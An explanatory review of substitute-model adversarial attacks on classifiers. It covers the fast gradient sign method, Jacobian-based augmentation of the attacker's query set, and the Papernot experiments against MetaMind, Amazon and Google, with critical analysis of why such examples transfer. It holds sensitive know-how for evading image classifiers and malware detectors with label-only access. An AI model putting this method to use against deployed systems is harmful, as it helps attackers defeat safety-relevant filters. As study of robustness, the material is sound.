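# Substitute-Model Attacks on Classifiers Without Gradient Access

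## What does it mean to attack a classifier without its gradients?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts emails into wanted and unwanted. Many classifiers misclassify inputs that someone has deliberately altered, sometimes so slightly that a person sees no difference. Most methods for finding such alterations use the classifier's gradient, which the attacker computes from its internal parameters. An attacker who can only use a classifier through a website doesn't have these parameters, and some classifiers, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient.

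A substitute-model attack is one way around both obstacles. The attacker trains their own model (the substitute) to imitate the classifier under attack (the target), finds inputs that mislead the substitute, and submits them to the target.

### Classifiers and small changes

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of d numbers, the features x = (x1, …, xd), and returns a label. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784, and researchers usually scale each pixel's brightness to between 0 and 1. Many classifiers first compute a score for every class, often a probability, and then report only the class with the highest score, discarding the scores themselves. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker who sees only labels is weaker than one who sees probabilities,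 but also more realistic.

An adversarial example for f at x is an input x* close to x with f(x*) ≠ f(x). The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The condition f(x*) ≠ f(x) requires only that the label change, and we can call the new label wrong because x* is close to x. With a larger change, the new label may be correct. If enough pixels of a 3 are changed, it becomes a 7, and a classifier that then answers 7 has made no mistake.

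Three measures of smallness are in common use. Write η = x* − x for the change.

- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |η1| + … + |ηd|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of η1² + … + ηd².
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature.

These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3, an ℓ2 norm of 8.4 and an ℓ1 norm of about 235. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 on all three, so it is the larger change by ℓ∞ but much smaller by the other two. The sensible choice of norm depends on what the attacker needs to keep small. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, disguised malicious PDF files by adding keywords, and used ℓ1 because it equals the number of keywords added. Work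 on substitutes mostly uses ℓ∞, and "perturbation size" here means the ℓ∞ norm unless another is named.

The minimal perturbation is the smallest change that alters the label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, call its size the robustness radius:

ρ(f, x) = min { ‖x̃ − x‖ : f(x̃) ≠ f(x) }.

The smallest perturbation that makes a classifier misclassify an input is a property of the classifier and the input, not of the attack. Most attacks find a larger one. Finding the smallest is a nonlinear, non-convex problem for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues only approximated it. The size of a "minimal" perturbation found this way is an upper bound on the true minimum.

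### What an attacker learns from a gradient

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters to lower a loss J(x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct class y a low score. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the input x. The resulting gradient, ∇J, is a list of d numbers, one per input feature (such as a pixel), each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. One backward pass through the network computes all d numbers, so the attacker learns whether to increase or decrease each feature to raise the loss.

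Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method on this:

x* = x + ε·sign(∇J(x, y)).

The sign function replaces each positive number with +1 and each negative number with −1, and leaves zero unchanged. Every feature with a non-zero gradient therefore moves up or down by exactly ε, which is the size of the perturbation.

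For a linear model with score w·x, using only the sign of each weight gives the largest increase in score when each feature may change by at most ε. A perturbation η adds w·η to the score, and each term wiηi is largest when ηi = ε·sign(wi), however small wi is. If the weights have average magnitude m, the total gain over d features is εmd. The gain grows with the number of features while the limit per feature stays fixed, so many changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the output. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, ten features give a gain of 0.05 and 784 features give 3.92.

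For logistic regression, which is linear except for its final squashing function, the method finds the worst possible perturbation of size ε. For a neural network, it only approximates that perturbation, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for it to work. With ε = 0.25, the error of a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, which is built from piecewise-linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

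Random changes work far less well, because their effects on the score mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations they computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

A single large step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which may be a poor guide further out. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

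x(0) = x,  x(t+1) = Clip{ x(t) + α·sign(∇J(x(t), y)) }.

The Clip operation pulls every feature back to within ε of its original value, so the total change never exceeds the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as a case of projected gradient descent, which takes a step and then returns to the nearest permitted point. Ten steps require ten backward passes, which take little compute for an attacker who has the model.

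### Two ways to have no gradient

The owner may hide the model behind an interface. Papernot and colleagues attacked a neural network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for its customers online and returned a label for each query. The network had a gradient, but nobody outside the company could compute it.

If such an interface returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate the gradient numerically by raising one feature slightly, querying again, and dividing the change in probability by the change in the feature. Doing this one pixel at a time takes 785 queries for an MNIST digit, one for the original image and one for each pixel. If the interface returns only labels, the two queries nearly always return the same label, so the estimate is zero. To the attacker, even a smooth network then behaves like a step function, which is flat except where it jumps.

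A decision tree is a step function on the inside too. It compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, and the leaf holds the answer. Here is a small tree with two features, both in [0, 1]:

- If x1 ≤ 0.5, the class is A when x2 ≤ 0.7 and otherwise B.
- If x1 > 0.5, the class is B when x2 ≤ 0.4 and otherwise A.

The inputs P = (0.48, 0.30) and Q = (0.10, 0.65) both satisfy x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.7, so both belong to class A.

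The tests cut the unit square into four rectangles, and the label is constant within each. Moving P by 0.001 in any direction leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient at P is zero. The gradient is also zero at Q and everywhere else except on the thresholds, where the output jumps and no gradient exists. Since sign(0) = 0, the fast gradient sign method returns P unchanged for any ε. Storing class probabilities in the leaves would not help, because they too are constant across each rectangle. Combining hundreds of trees into a forest would not help either, because it only produces more and smaller flat pieces. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the closest training points, are also piecewise constant, as Yang and colleagues note.

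These situations call for different remedies. Someone attacking a hidden network has to query it to get information. Someone who has a decision tree can read its thresholds directly, but gradient methods don't work on it, so they may still want a substitute. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF malware detectors, advises attackers to optimise against a surrogate with a smoother objective function and then test the results on the target. That reasoning applies whether or not the target is secret.

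In an in-between case, a gradient exists but is too close to zero to use. Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks seemed much harder to evade than support vector machines, another common type of classifier, and traced this to flat regions where their gradient search stalled. Evasion improved once they added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files, so the apparent robustness was partly a failure of the search. Defenders can create such flat regions deliberately, a practice that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) call gradient masking in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

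### What the attacker can see

"Black box" is a loose term. Wiyatno and colleagues use it for an attacker who can observe only the target's outputs, without specifying whether those are labels or probabilities. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) instead sorts attacks by the information they use, and the table below broadly follows that scheme.

| Access | What the attacker has | What it permits |
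|---|---|---|
| Full model | Structure and parameters | Gradient attacks on smooth models; region-based attacks on trees and nearest neighbours |
| Probabilities | A score for each class on every query | Numerical estimates of the gradient |
| Label only | The chosen class on every query | Boundary-based attacks; substitute attacks with a few starting inputs |
| Training data | The target's own training set, or similar data | A substitute trained without queries; with the full model, faster region-based attacks |

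Substitute attacks and boundary-based attacks, which follow the target's decision boundary towards the original input, can both work from labels alone. The substitute method of Papernot and colleagues starts from a small set of plausible inputs, such as ten images of each digit, while the boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from one input, however distant, that the target already labels differently. Region-based attacks search for the closest region with another label, and their exact form requires access to the whole model. A region-based attack that finds smaller changes than a substitute attack has therefore also used far more information about the target.

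Training data is hard to place in a ranking of access, since an attacker may have plenty of data and no queries, or the reverse. *SoK* (Suya, 2023), a systematisation of the literature on image classifiers, treats the amount and quality of the attacker's auxiliary data as a separate dimension from how detailed the feedback is and whether the attacker may query interactively. Once Suya had matched attacks by their assumptions, an initially weak baseline, strengthened with substitute models, overturned the claims of the paper that had used it for comparison.

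Surveys also disagree about how to categorize substitute-model attacks. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) counts substitute training as a decision-based attack because it can be done with labels alone. *Back in Black* (2021) and *BlackboxBench* (2023) put transfer attacks in a separate category and reserve "decision-based" for attacks that work on the target directly. A reader comparing "decision-based" results across papers should check which definition each paper uses.

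### Where substitutes came from

The idea goes back to two papers from 2013. In one, published in conference proceedings that year and online in 2017, Biggio and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects 100 files from the same source as the training data, labels them with the target classifier, and trains a surrogate on those labels. Each target had been trained on 500 files. Attacks computed on the surrogate evaded the targets only slightly less often than attacks computed with full knowledge. The method needed a differentiable surrogate of the same type as the target, and they left decision trees to future work.

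Szegedy and colleagues showed that an input made to mislead one model can also mislead another trained independently. They split the MNIST training images into two disjoint halves, trained networks on each, and computed near-minimal perturbations for one network at a time. Perturbations made for one network caused 5.9% errors on a network of the same design trained on the other half. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel (root mean square), the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. A perturbation that barely crosses one model's decision boundary often fails to cross another's, so attackers who use substitutes have reason to make perturbations larger than the substitute requires.

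### Two measures of success

An evaluator can fix a budget ε and count how many altered inputs the target misclassifies. Papernot and colleagues did this with MetaMind's network, which misclassified 84.24% of digits altered with ε = 0.3. The transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples made on one model that another also misclassifies, is an error rate of this kind. When measured against the true labels, it includes inputs the target would have misclassified without any alteration. MetaMind's network misclassified 5.03% of unaltered digits.

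Alternatively, the evaluator can let the attack search for the smallest change that works on each input and report the average size. Szegedy and colleagues reported the average minimum distortion, and Brendel and colleagues reported the median squared ℓ2 distance. An error rate would be useless for the boundary attack because every input it visits is already adversarial.

The two measures can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier has minimal perturbations of 0.01, 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9 on four inputs, and another has 0.2 on all four. The averages are 0.455 and 0.2, so the first looks more robust. At ε = 0.1, a perfect attack fools the first on half the inputs and the second on none. At ε = 0.3, it still fools the first on half, but it fools the second on all four. An error rate at one ε is a single point on the curve of error rate against perturbation size, and an average reduces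 that curve to one number. Biggio and colleagues plotted the full curve, with the share of malicious files missed against the number of keywords added, which is more informative than either measure.

The ranking of attacks can also depend on the measure. The fast gradient sign method scores well on error rate when ε is large, but it changes every input by the full ε, even when a smaller change would have worked. To compare it with attacks that minimise the change, Brendel and colleagues searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. On MNIST the median squared change per pixel was still 0.042, about 19 times the 0.0022 of the Carlini and Wagner attack, a slower gradient method designed to find small changes.

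## How does an attacker train a substitute from labels alone?

Biggio and colleagues trained their surrogates on 100 real files, which is too few for a neural network that reads raw pixels. When Papernot and colleagues trained one on 150 handwritten digits, it classified only 24.86% of test digits correctly. To get more training data, their algorithm derives synthetic inputs from these digits and sends them to the target for labels. With those added, the same network reached 81.20% accuracy.

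The attacker needs only a model whose decision boundaries lie close to the target's, which can take far fewer queries than recovering the target's parameters. Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes with more than 100,000 parameters using as few as 2,000 queries, though with no guarantee of accuracy. They cite an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that used 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network.

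### The five steps

1. **Collect a starting set S0.** It contains a few inputs of the kind the target handles, such as ten images of each digit.
2. **Choose an architecture.** The attacker knows what goes into the target and what comes out, and picks a suitable type of model, such as a convolutional network for images. The substitute must be differentiable, because step 5 needs its derivatives.
3. **Label the set.** The attacker submits each input to the target and records the answer.
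4. **Train the substitute** on the labelled set.
5. **Augment the set.** The attacker uses the substitute's derivatives to make one new input from each existing one, then returns to step 3.

Papernot and colleagues call each pass through steps 3 to 5 a substitute epoch and number the passes from ρ = 0. They retrained the network from scratch on every pass. Labels from earlier passes remain valid, so an attacker who stores them only needs to query the target on the new inputs.

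### Choosing the next queries

Step 5 distinguishes this method from ordinary training on someone else's labels. Let Fj(x) be the substitute's score for class j. The Jacobian of F at x is a table with one row per class and one column per feature. The entry in row j and column i is the derivative ∂Fj/∂xi, the rate at which the score for class j changes as feature i increases. For an MNIST substitute, the Jacobian has 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries.

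The attacker looks up the label that the target gave x, written Õ(x), and takes the row for that class. They keep only the signs and move every feature by a fixed step λ, which was 0.1 in most of the experiments:

x′ = x + λ·sign(JF(x)[Õ(x)]).

The next training set contains all the old inputs and all the new ones:

S(ρ+1) = { x + λ·sign(JF(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S(ρ) } ∪ S(ρ).

This method is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. Its formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but the attacker uses the resulting input to query the target, and the label is useful whichever class the target returns. The derivatives come from the substitute, so computing them requires no queries. Each new input needs one query regardless of how many features it has, whereas the number of queries needed to estimate a gradient numerically grows with the number of features.

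For example, suppose the target is the two-feature tree introduced earlier, which labels the point P = (0.48, 0.30) as A. If the substitute's Jacobian row for class A at P is (−2.0, 0.3), its signs are (−1, +1). With λ = 0.1, the new input is (0.38, 0.40), which the tree also labels A.

A positive step raises the substitute's score for the label the input already has. In the example, it moves the input away from the threshold at x1 = 0.5, so the attacker learns little from the tree's label. With λ = −0.1, the new input would be (0.58, 0.20). The tree labels that point B, so the attacker would know that a boundary lies between the two points.

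Papernot and colleagues justify the method by the intuition that where the substitute's output changes quickly, the target's probably does too, and that a changing output takes more labelled points to capture than a constant one. The method also spares the attacker from querying every possible input, which would be impossible because there are about 10^1888 possible images with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel.

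Choosing query points at random doesn't work either. When Papernot and colleagues used Gaussian noise to select them, the substitutes failed to learn. They suggest this is because noise doesn't represent the inputs the target normally receives. A target trained to classify ten digits must assign one of those ten labels even to noise, and that label gives the attacker almost no information about the boundary between 3s and 8s. Augmented inputs stay near real digits, at least for the first few passes.

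The failure may be specific to attackers who see only labels. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on substitute training for image classifiers. The attack in one of those papers queried with noise, but the target returned probabilities and the substitute had the same architecture as the target.

### Alternating the step and sampling the set

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, added two refinements, which the published version of the original paper also uses.

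The first, the periodic step size, reverses the sign of λ after every τ passes:

λ(ρ) = λ·(−1)^⌊ρ/τ⌋.

With τ = 3, the first three augmentations step forwards, the next three backwards, and so on. Papernot and colleagues think alternating helps because repeated steps in one direction push synthetic inputs outside the permitted range. Six steps of 0.1 can move a pixel by 0.6, and a pixel that reaches 0 or 1 has to stop there. The tree example suggests that alternating may also help because backward steps send inputs towards the substitute's boundary. Papernot and colleagues also tried shrinking the step over time but saw no substantial gain.

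The other refinement, reservoir sampling, limits the number of queries. Plain augmentation doubles the set on each pass, so n starting inputs grow to n·2^ρ after ρ passes. With reservoir sampling, the set doubles only for the first σ passes, and each later pass augments just κ randomly chosen inputs. To choose them, the procedure fills κ slots with the first κ inputs in the set. For each later input, it draws a random position among all the inputs read so far, including the new one. If that position is one of the κ slots, the new input replaces the one there. This gives every input in the set the same chance of selection.

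Reservoir sampling is designed for lists of unknown length. Here the attacker knows the length, so any uniform random sample of κ inputs would do as well. The saving comes from the fixed κ, which turns doubling into steady growth. The total number of queries after ρ passes is

n·2^σ + κ·(ρ − σ).

Papernot and colleagues used σ = 3 and κ = 400, which gives these totals:

| Starting inputs | Augmentations | Method | Calculation | Queries |
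|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | Plain | 100·2^3 | 800 |
| 100 | 6 | Plain | 100·2^6 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 6 | Reservoir sampling | 800 + 400·3 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10 | Plain | 100·2^10 | 102,400 |
| 100 | 10 | Reservoir sampling | 800 + 400·7 | 3,600 |

With σ = τ = 3, neither refinement affects the first three augmentations, so an attack that stops at 800 queries is the same with or without them.

### How closely did the substitutes match?

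To test the refinements, Papernot and colleagues trained several kinds of target on the 50,000 MNIST training images, then trained a substitute for each, starting with 100 test images. The table shows the percentage of MNIST test images on which each substitute matched its target at ρ = 9. Random guessing would match about 10%. Decision trees were much harder to match and are covered in a later section.

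| Substitute | Neural network target | Logistic regression target | Support vector machine target | Nearest-neighbour target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, plain | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 81.83 |
| Neural network, alternating step | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 85.67 |
| Neural network, both refinements | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 82.46 |
| Logistic regression, plain | 64.93 | 72.00 | 71.56 | 70.74 |
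| Logistic regression, alternating step | 69.20 | 84.01 | 82.19 | 71.02 |
| Logistic regression, both refinements | 67.85 | 78.94 | 79.20 | 70.92 |

Alternating the step raised all eight match rates, by between 0.3 and 12 points. Reservoir sampling then lowered all eight, though it used far fewer queries. Papernot and colleagues' claim that the combination still beats plain augmentation holds for seven of the eight pairs, but the neural network imitating a support vector machine did slightly worse with both refinements than with neither.

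Logistic regression imitates the target less well in most of these cases, but it takes little compute to train and stops improving early, after 1,600 queries according to the 2016 paper and 800 according to the published version of the original paper.

Support vector machines made poor substitutes. They have no Jacobian of the required kind, so Papernot and colleagues instead moved each input at right angles to the decision boundary. These substitutes matched 79.80% of another support vector machine's labels but only about 12% of a neural network's or a logistic regression's, which is barely better than guessing. Papernot and colleagues attribute the poor match to the way support vector machines learn their boundaries, but they did not test this explanation.

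### MetaMind and the traffic signs

In the best-known experiment, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST images to MetaMind, whose service trained a network on them for 36 hours. They knew the network's accuracy, 94.97%, but nothing about its design. They then attacked it with two substitutes that had the same architecture as each other. One started from 150 images from the MNIST test set, the other from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

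After six augmentations, the MNIST-based substitute classified 81.20% of test digits correctly, and it had hardly improved since the fourth. The one based on drawn digits reached 67.00%, up from 40.64% two augmentations earlier, and was still improving quickly. Papernot and colleagues then altered all 10,000 MNIST test images with the fast gradient sign method and sent them to MetaMind. At ε = 0.3, the MNIST-based substitute produced the 84.24% transfer rate mentioned earlier, and the other reached 78.72%. The small gap is good evidence that the attack doesn't require the target's own kind of data.

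The paper gives the number of training samples as 100·2^6 = 6,400, which is correct for the substitute trained from 100 drawn digits. For the MNIST-based substitute, which produced the paper's main result, the same formula gives 150·2^6 = 9,600.

The paper reports this substitute's accuracy, 81.20%, but not how often it agrees with the target. Since the target is right about 95% of the time, the two must agree on roughly 76% to 86% of inputs. The attack fooled the target even though the substitute was far from an exact copy.

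The attacker could cause errors but had little control over which wrong label each image received. At ε = 0.25, MetaMind's network labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, and as ε grew, it labelled most digits of every kind as 4s or 8s. The attack would therefore not suit someone who needs a 3 to be labelled as a 5.

Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on a traffic-sign classifier they had trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Each image was 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 features. Two substitutes started from 1,000 images and reached 71.42% accuracy, while a third started from 500 and reached 60.12%. At ε = 0.3, the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs.

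This experiment used labels less efficiently than the one with digits. Doubling a set of 1,000 images six times takes 64,000 queries, and starting with 500 images takes 32,000. The target itself was trained on 35,000 images, so an attacker who can get labels for 64,000 has little need for an algorithm that reduces the number of labels required.

The two experiments also measure ε on different scales. Papernot and colleagues rescaled the traffic-sign images by their standard deviation, so ε = 0.3 there appears to mean 0.3 standard deviations, whereas on MNIST it means 0.3 of the full range from black to white. They observe that for ε below 0.3, the altered signs transfer better than digits altered with the same ε, and attribute this to the signs' larger number of features. The difference in scale could also explain some of the better transfer.

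In the earlier experiment, the starting images and the images later altered came from the same test set. *PRADA* (2018), a paper on detecting model theft, repeated the attack but made sure that its test set and the attacker's set contained different physical images, and it contrasts this with the earlier experiment.

### Amazon and Google

The other two targets came from Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API, services that trained a classifier automatically from uploaded data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training images to both services. Amazon's classifier reached 92.17% accuracy and Google's reached 92%. They discarded the confidence values that Amazon's service returned with its labels. Training for each substitute started with 100 test images. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 altered digits that each service misclassified at ε = 0.3.

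| Queries | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |
| 2,000, both refinements | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |

The figures in both papers' abstracts, 96.19% and 88.94%, come from the attack that used the fewest queries in the table. After training a substitute with 800 queries, the attacker could use it to alter any number of digits without querying the target again.

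Papernot and colleagues found in Amazon's documentation that the service trained a logistic regression. This explains Amazon's result, because the fast gradient sign method works extremely well on logistic regressions and the substitute was also one. The researchers never learned which technique Google used, so Google's classifier is the fairer test of an attack on an unknown model.

The table doesn't show clearly whether the refinements help against a real service. Against Google, cutting the queries from 6,400 to 2,000 lowered the neural network substitute's result by 5.6 points and raised the logistic regression substitute's by 5.7. These differences could be chance, since the table doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

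### What affects the transfer rate?

Papernot and colleagues trained their own MNIST target to avoid burdening MetaMind's service, and attacked it with nine substitutes of different designs. At ε = 0.4, the substitute with the same architecture as the target had the highest transfer rate, 75.74%. The other five with convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, had rates between 61.17% and 65.95%. The three without convolutional layers had rates of 43.48%, 47.03% and 54.45%.

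Papernot and colleagues conclude that architecture has a limited impact. This is true of the number and size of the layers and the type of activation function, which made little difference among the five, but it understates the effect of the convolutional layers. Substitutes without them did about 15 points worse on average. Papernot and colleagues also note that at larger ε, all the substitutes except the exact copy level off between 72.24% and 80.21%, but an attacker who can make changes that large hardly needs a good substitute.

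They also claim that a substitute's accuracy does not correlate strongly with its transfer rate. Their evidence is the traffic-sign substitute that started from 500 images. It was 11 points less accurate than the other two, but its examples transferred about as well or better. One of the other two had the same architecture, so the comparison is fair, but it is a single case.

Across the nine MNIST substitutes, accuracy and transfer rate have a correlation of about 0.88, or 0.81 without the exact copy of the target. Most of this correlation arises because convolutional layers raise both. Among the five convolutional networks that aren't copies of the target, the most accurate had a transfer rate of 64.28% and the least accurate 63.44%. Low accuracy is therefore a useful warning sign, but accuracy does little to predict transfer once the attacker has a suitable type of substitute.

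Changing the augmentation step λ moved the substitute's accuracy by no more than 3 points, but it could change the transfer rate much more. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the transfer rate at ε = 0.25 from 22.35% to 10.82%. At ε = 0.5, the two settings gave similar rates of 82.07% and 85.22%.

In those figures, doubling ε from 0.25 to 0.5 almost quadrupled the transfer rate, a bigger effect than any choice of substitute had. Extra passes of augmentation had a far smaller effect. Once the substitute's accuracy had levelled off, they added between 3 and 9 points to the transfer rate for ε up to 0.3 and slightly reduced it for larger ε.

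The size of the change also matters for attacks that alter only some pixels. Papernot and colleagues tested one that ranks pixels by how strongly they push the substitute towards a chosen wrong class, then changes the highest-ranked ones. When it changed 7.14% of the pixels (56 of 784) from one extreme of brightness to the other, the average transfer rate was 14.70%. Changing 28.57% raised the rate to 55.53%. When the changes had equal ℓ1 norms, neither this method nor the fast gradient sign method was consistently better.

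### How far do these results carry?

MNIST digits stay readable under unusually large perturbations because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. At ε = 0.3, a black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, which leaves enough contrast for a person to read the digit. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would undo nearly all of the change. At ε = 0.5, the attacker could turn the whole image a uniform grey, which has no correct label. Photographs contain many intermediate shades, so an ε of 0.3 on the same scale damages them far more.

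The 84.24% transfer rate is also specific to one network, MetaMind's. Against the local target, examples from a substitute with the same architecture as the one used on MetaMind transferred at 22.35% for ε = 0.25 and 75.74% for ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.3 the rate was presumably between those two figures, and so well below MetaMind's, although both targets were neural networks trained on the same digits. All three commercial classifiers were weak for MNIST, with accuracies of 92% to 95%. The ten target networks trained in *PRADA* averaged 98%.

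A later attack on MNIST classifiers using the same method was much less successful. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, attacked four generative classifiers, all with accuracies above 98%. Such classifiers model what the images of each class look like and choose the class that best accounts for the input. Li and colleagues trained a substitute on labels alone with Jacobian-based augmentation, then applied projected gradient descent, a stronger method than the single gradient step. The examples fooled the substitute almost every time, but the targets still classified between 56% and 69% of them correctly for ε up to 0.3. When the attacker could use the targets' own gradients, those accuracies fell to between 6% and 31%.

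Giving the attacker more information helped only a little. When Li and colleagues used a substitute trained on the original training data and the targets' probabilities, the attack still left the targets with accuracies of about 49% to 53%. Having to learn from labels therefore does not fully explain why attacks transfer poorly to these classifiers.

The mixed record matters because the attack became a standard test. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) reports that many researchers had used it to show that their defences held up against attackers without access to the model. Against one defended classifier, the substitute attack succeeded only 69% of the time, even with ε = 64/255, a change large enough that people could no longer recognise the images. The paper's own attack, which assumed more knowledge of the target, succeeded 100% of the time. A classifier may therefore withstand the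 substitute attack only because the attack is weak.

The MetaMind, Amazon and Google results showed in 2016 and 2017 that labels alone could be enough to mislead a commercial classifier, and the algorithm is still used as a baseline. *DeepTracer* (2025) proposes a watermark for identifying stolen models and tests it against model-stealing attacks that include Jacobian-based augmentation, adapted to targets that return only the top label. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls the method seminal and lists successors that choose queries in other ways, such as picking inputs on which several substitutes disagree.

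Later experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues refine the advice on architecture. They trained substitutes in 180 configurations against each of three targets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using only labels and between 1,000 and 45,000 queries. They measured how well the substitutes copied the targets, not how well adversarial examples transferred. They recommend choosing an architecture to suit the complexity of the attacker's data rather than that of the target. They also found that substitutes reproduce a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so an accurate target is easier to copy than an inaccurate one.

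## Why do examples made on a substitute fool another model?

The attack on MetaMind worked even though the substitute was far from an exact copy of the target. The attacker only needs a change to the input that raises the loss of both models. A short derivation shows when a change made using the substitute will also raise the target's loss.

### The first-order account

Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at x, and ĝ the gradient of the substitute's loss. The attacker can compute ĝ but not g. A small change η to x raises the target's loss by about η·g, a first-order approximation that ignores the loss's curvature near x.

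The fast gradient sign method, applied to the substitute, makes the change η = ε·s with s = sign(ĝ). The target's loss then rises by about

ε·s·g = ε·(s1g1 + … + sdgd).

If the two gradients have the same sign on feature i, the term sigi equals |gi|, and if they have opposite signs, it equals −|gi|. Write ‖g‖1 for the sum of all the |gi|, and a for s·g divided by that sum. Then

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖1 · a.

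The size ‖g‖1 measures how sensitive the target is to small changes. The alignment a lies between −1 and 1 and measures how well the substitute's gradient signs match the target's, giving most weight to the features that affect the target most. An attacker who has the target's own gradient gets a = 1. When there are many features, random signs give a value close to 0.

For example, suppose the target computes the score 3x1 − 2x2 + x3 − 1.2 and answers A if the score is positive and B otherwise. At x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) the score is 0.3, so the label is A. The attacker wants to lower the score, so the loss is the negative of the score. The table shows the results for two linear substitutes with ε = 0.1.

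| Substitute's weights | Change to x | Change in the target's score | New score | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −4, 2) | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.6 | −0.3 | B |
| (−1, −4, 2) | (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | +0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.3 | A |

A substitute with weights (1, −4, 2) is unlike the target, but all its signs match, so the alignment a is 1 and the attack works as well as one made on the target itself. A substitute with weights (−1, −4, 2) has two of the three signs right, but the wrong one is on the target's most important feature. Its effect cancels that of the other two, so a = 0. Each attack lowers its own substitute's score by 0.7, so the attacker can't tell which will transfer without querying the target.

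The size of the target's gradient matters too. If we divide the target's weights by ten and adjust the constant so that the score at x is still 0.3, the well-aligned attack lowers the score by only 0.06 and the label stays A.

The formula is exact for linear models but only a guide for neural networks, especially at ε = 0.3, which is not a small change.

### Do separately trained models have similar gradients?

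Papernot and colleagues tested whether the loss gradients of their MNIST substitutes were correlated with the target's. For each of 10,000 test images, they computed the sign of the gradient at every pixel for both models. If the two models' signs were independent, the share of images on which both are positive at a given pixel would equal the product of each model's share of positive signs there. A chi-square statistic adds up the departures from this over all 784 pixels. It was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes, compared with 596 for random signs, so the gradients are correlated.

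A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the two models' gradient signs are strongly correlated, because the statistic grows with the number of images. If every gradient were positive half the time and the correlation were the same at every pixel, a score of 61,403 would mean that the signs agree about 59% of the time, and 88,813 would mean about 61%, compared with 50% by chance. The design with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate at ε = 0.4, so the statistic doesn't predict which substitute will work best. Where the signs agree may be more informative. Agreement was highest in the centre of the image, where the digits are, and it rose as the substitute was trained.

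Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a version of the formula for attacks that limit the ℓ2 norm, where the alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The choice of norm can matter. For the substitute with weights (−1, −4, 2), the cosine is 0.41, so an ℓ2 attack based on that substitute would lower the target's score even though the sign attack has no effect.

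They tested the account by training classifiers to separate 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for each target and 5,900 different ones for each substitute, with no queries at all. For each learning algorithm they trained a simple version and a complex one, mostly by varying the regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. Three results bear on transfer:

- **Gradient size.** With the same learning algorithm, the simpler target had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. This doesn't extend to comparisons between algorithms. The complex logistic regression had the largest gradients of all but was not the easiest to fool.
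- **Alignment.** The better the gradients aligned, the closer the substitute attack came to matching a direct attack on the target.
- **Variability of the loss.** If the substitute's loss changes a lot when it is retrained on a fresh sample of the same kind of data, the attack may climb a peak that exists only in that one substitute. Simpler substitutes had less variable losses, and their examples transferred better.

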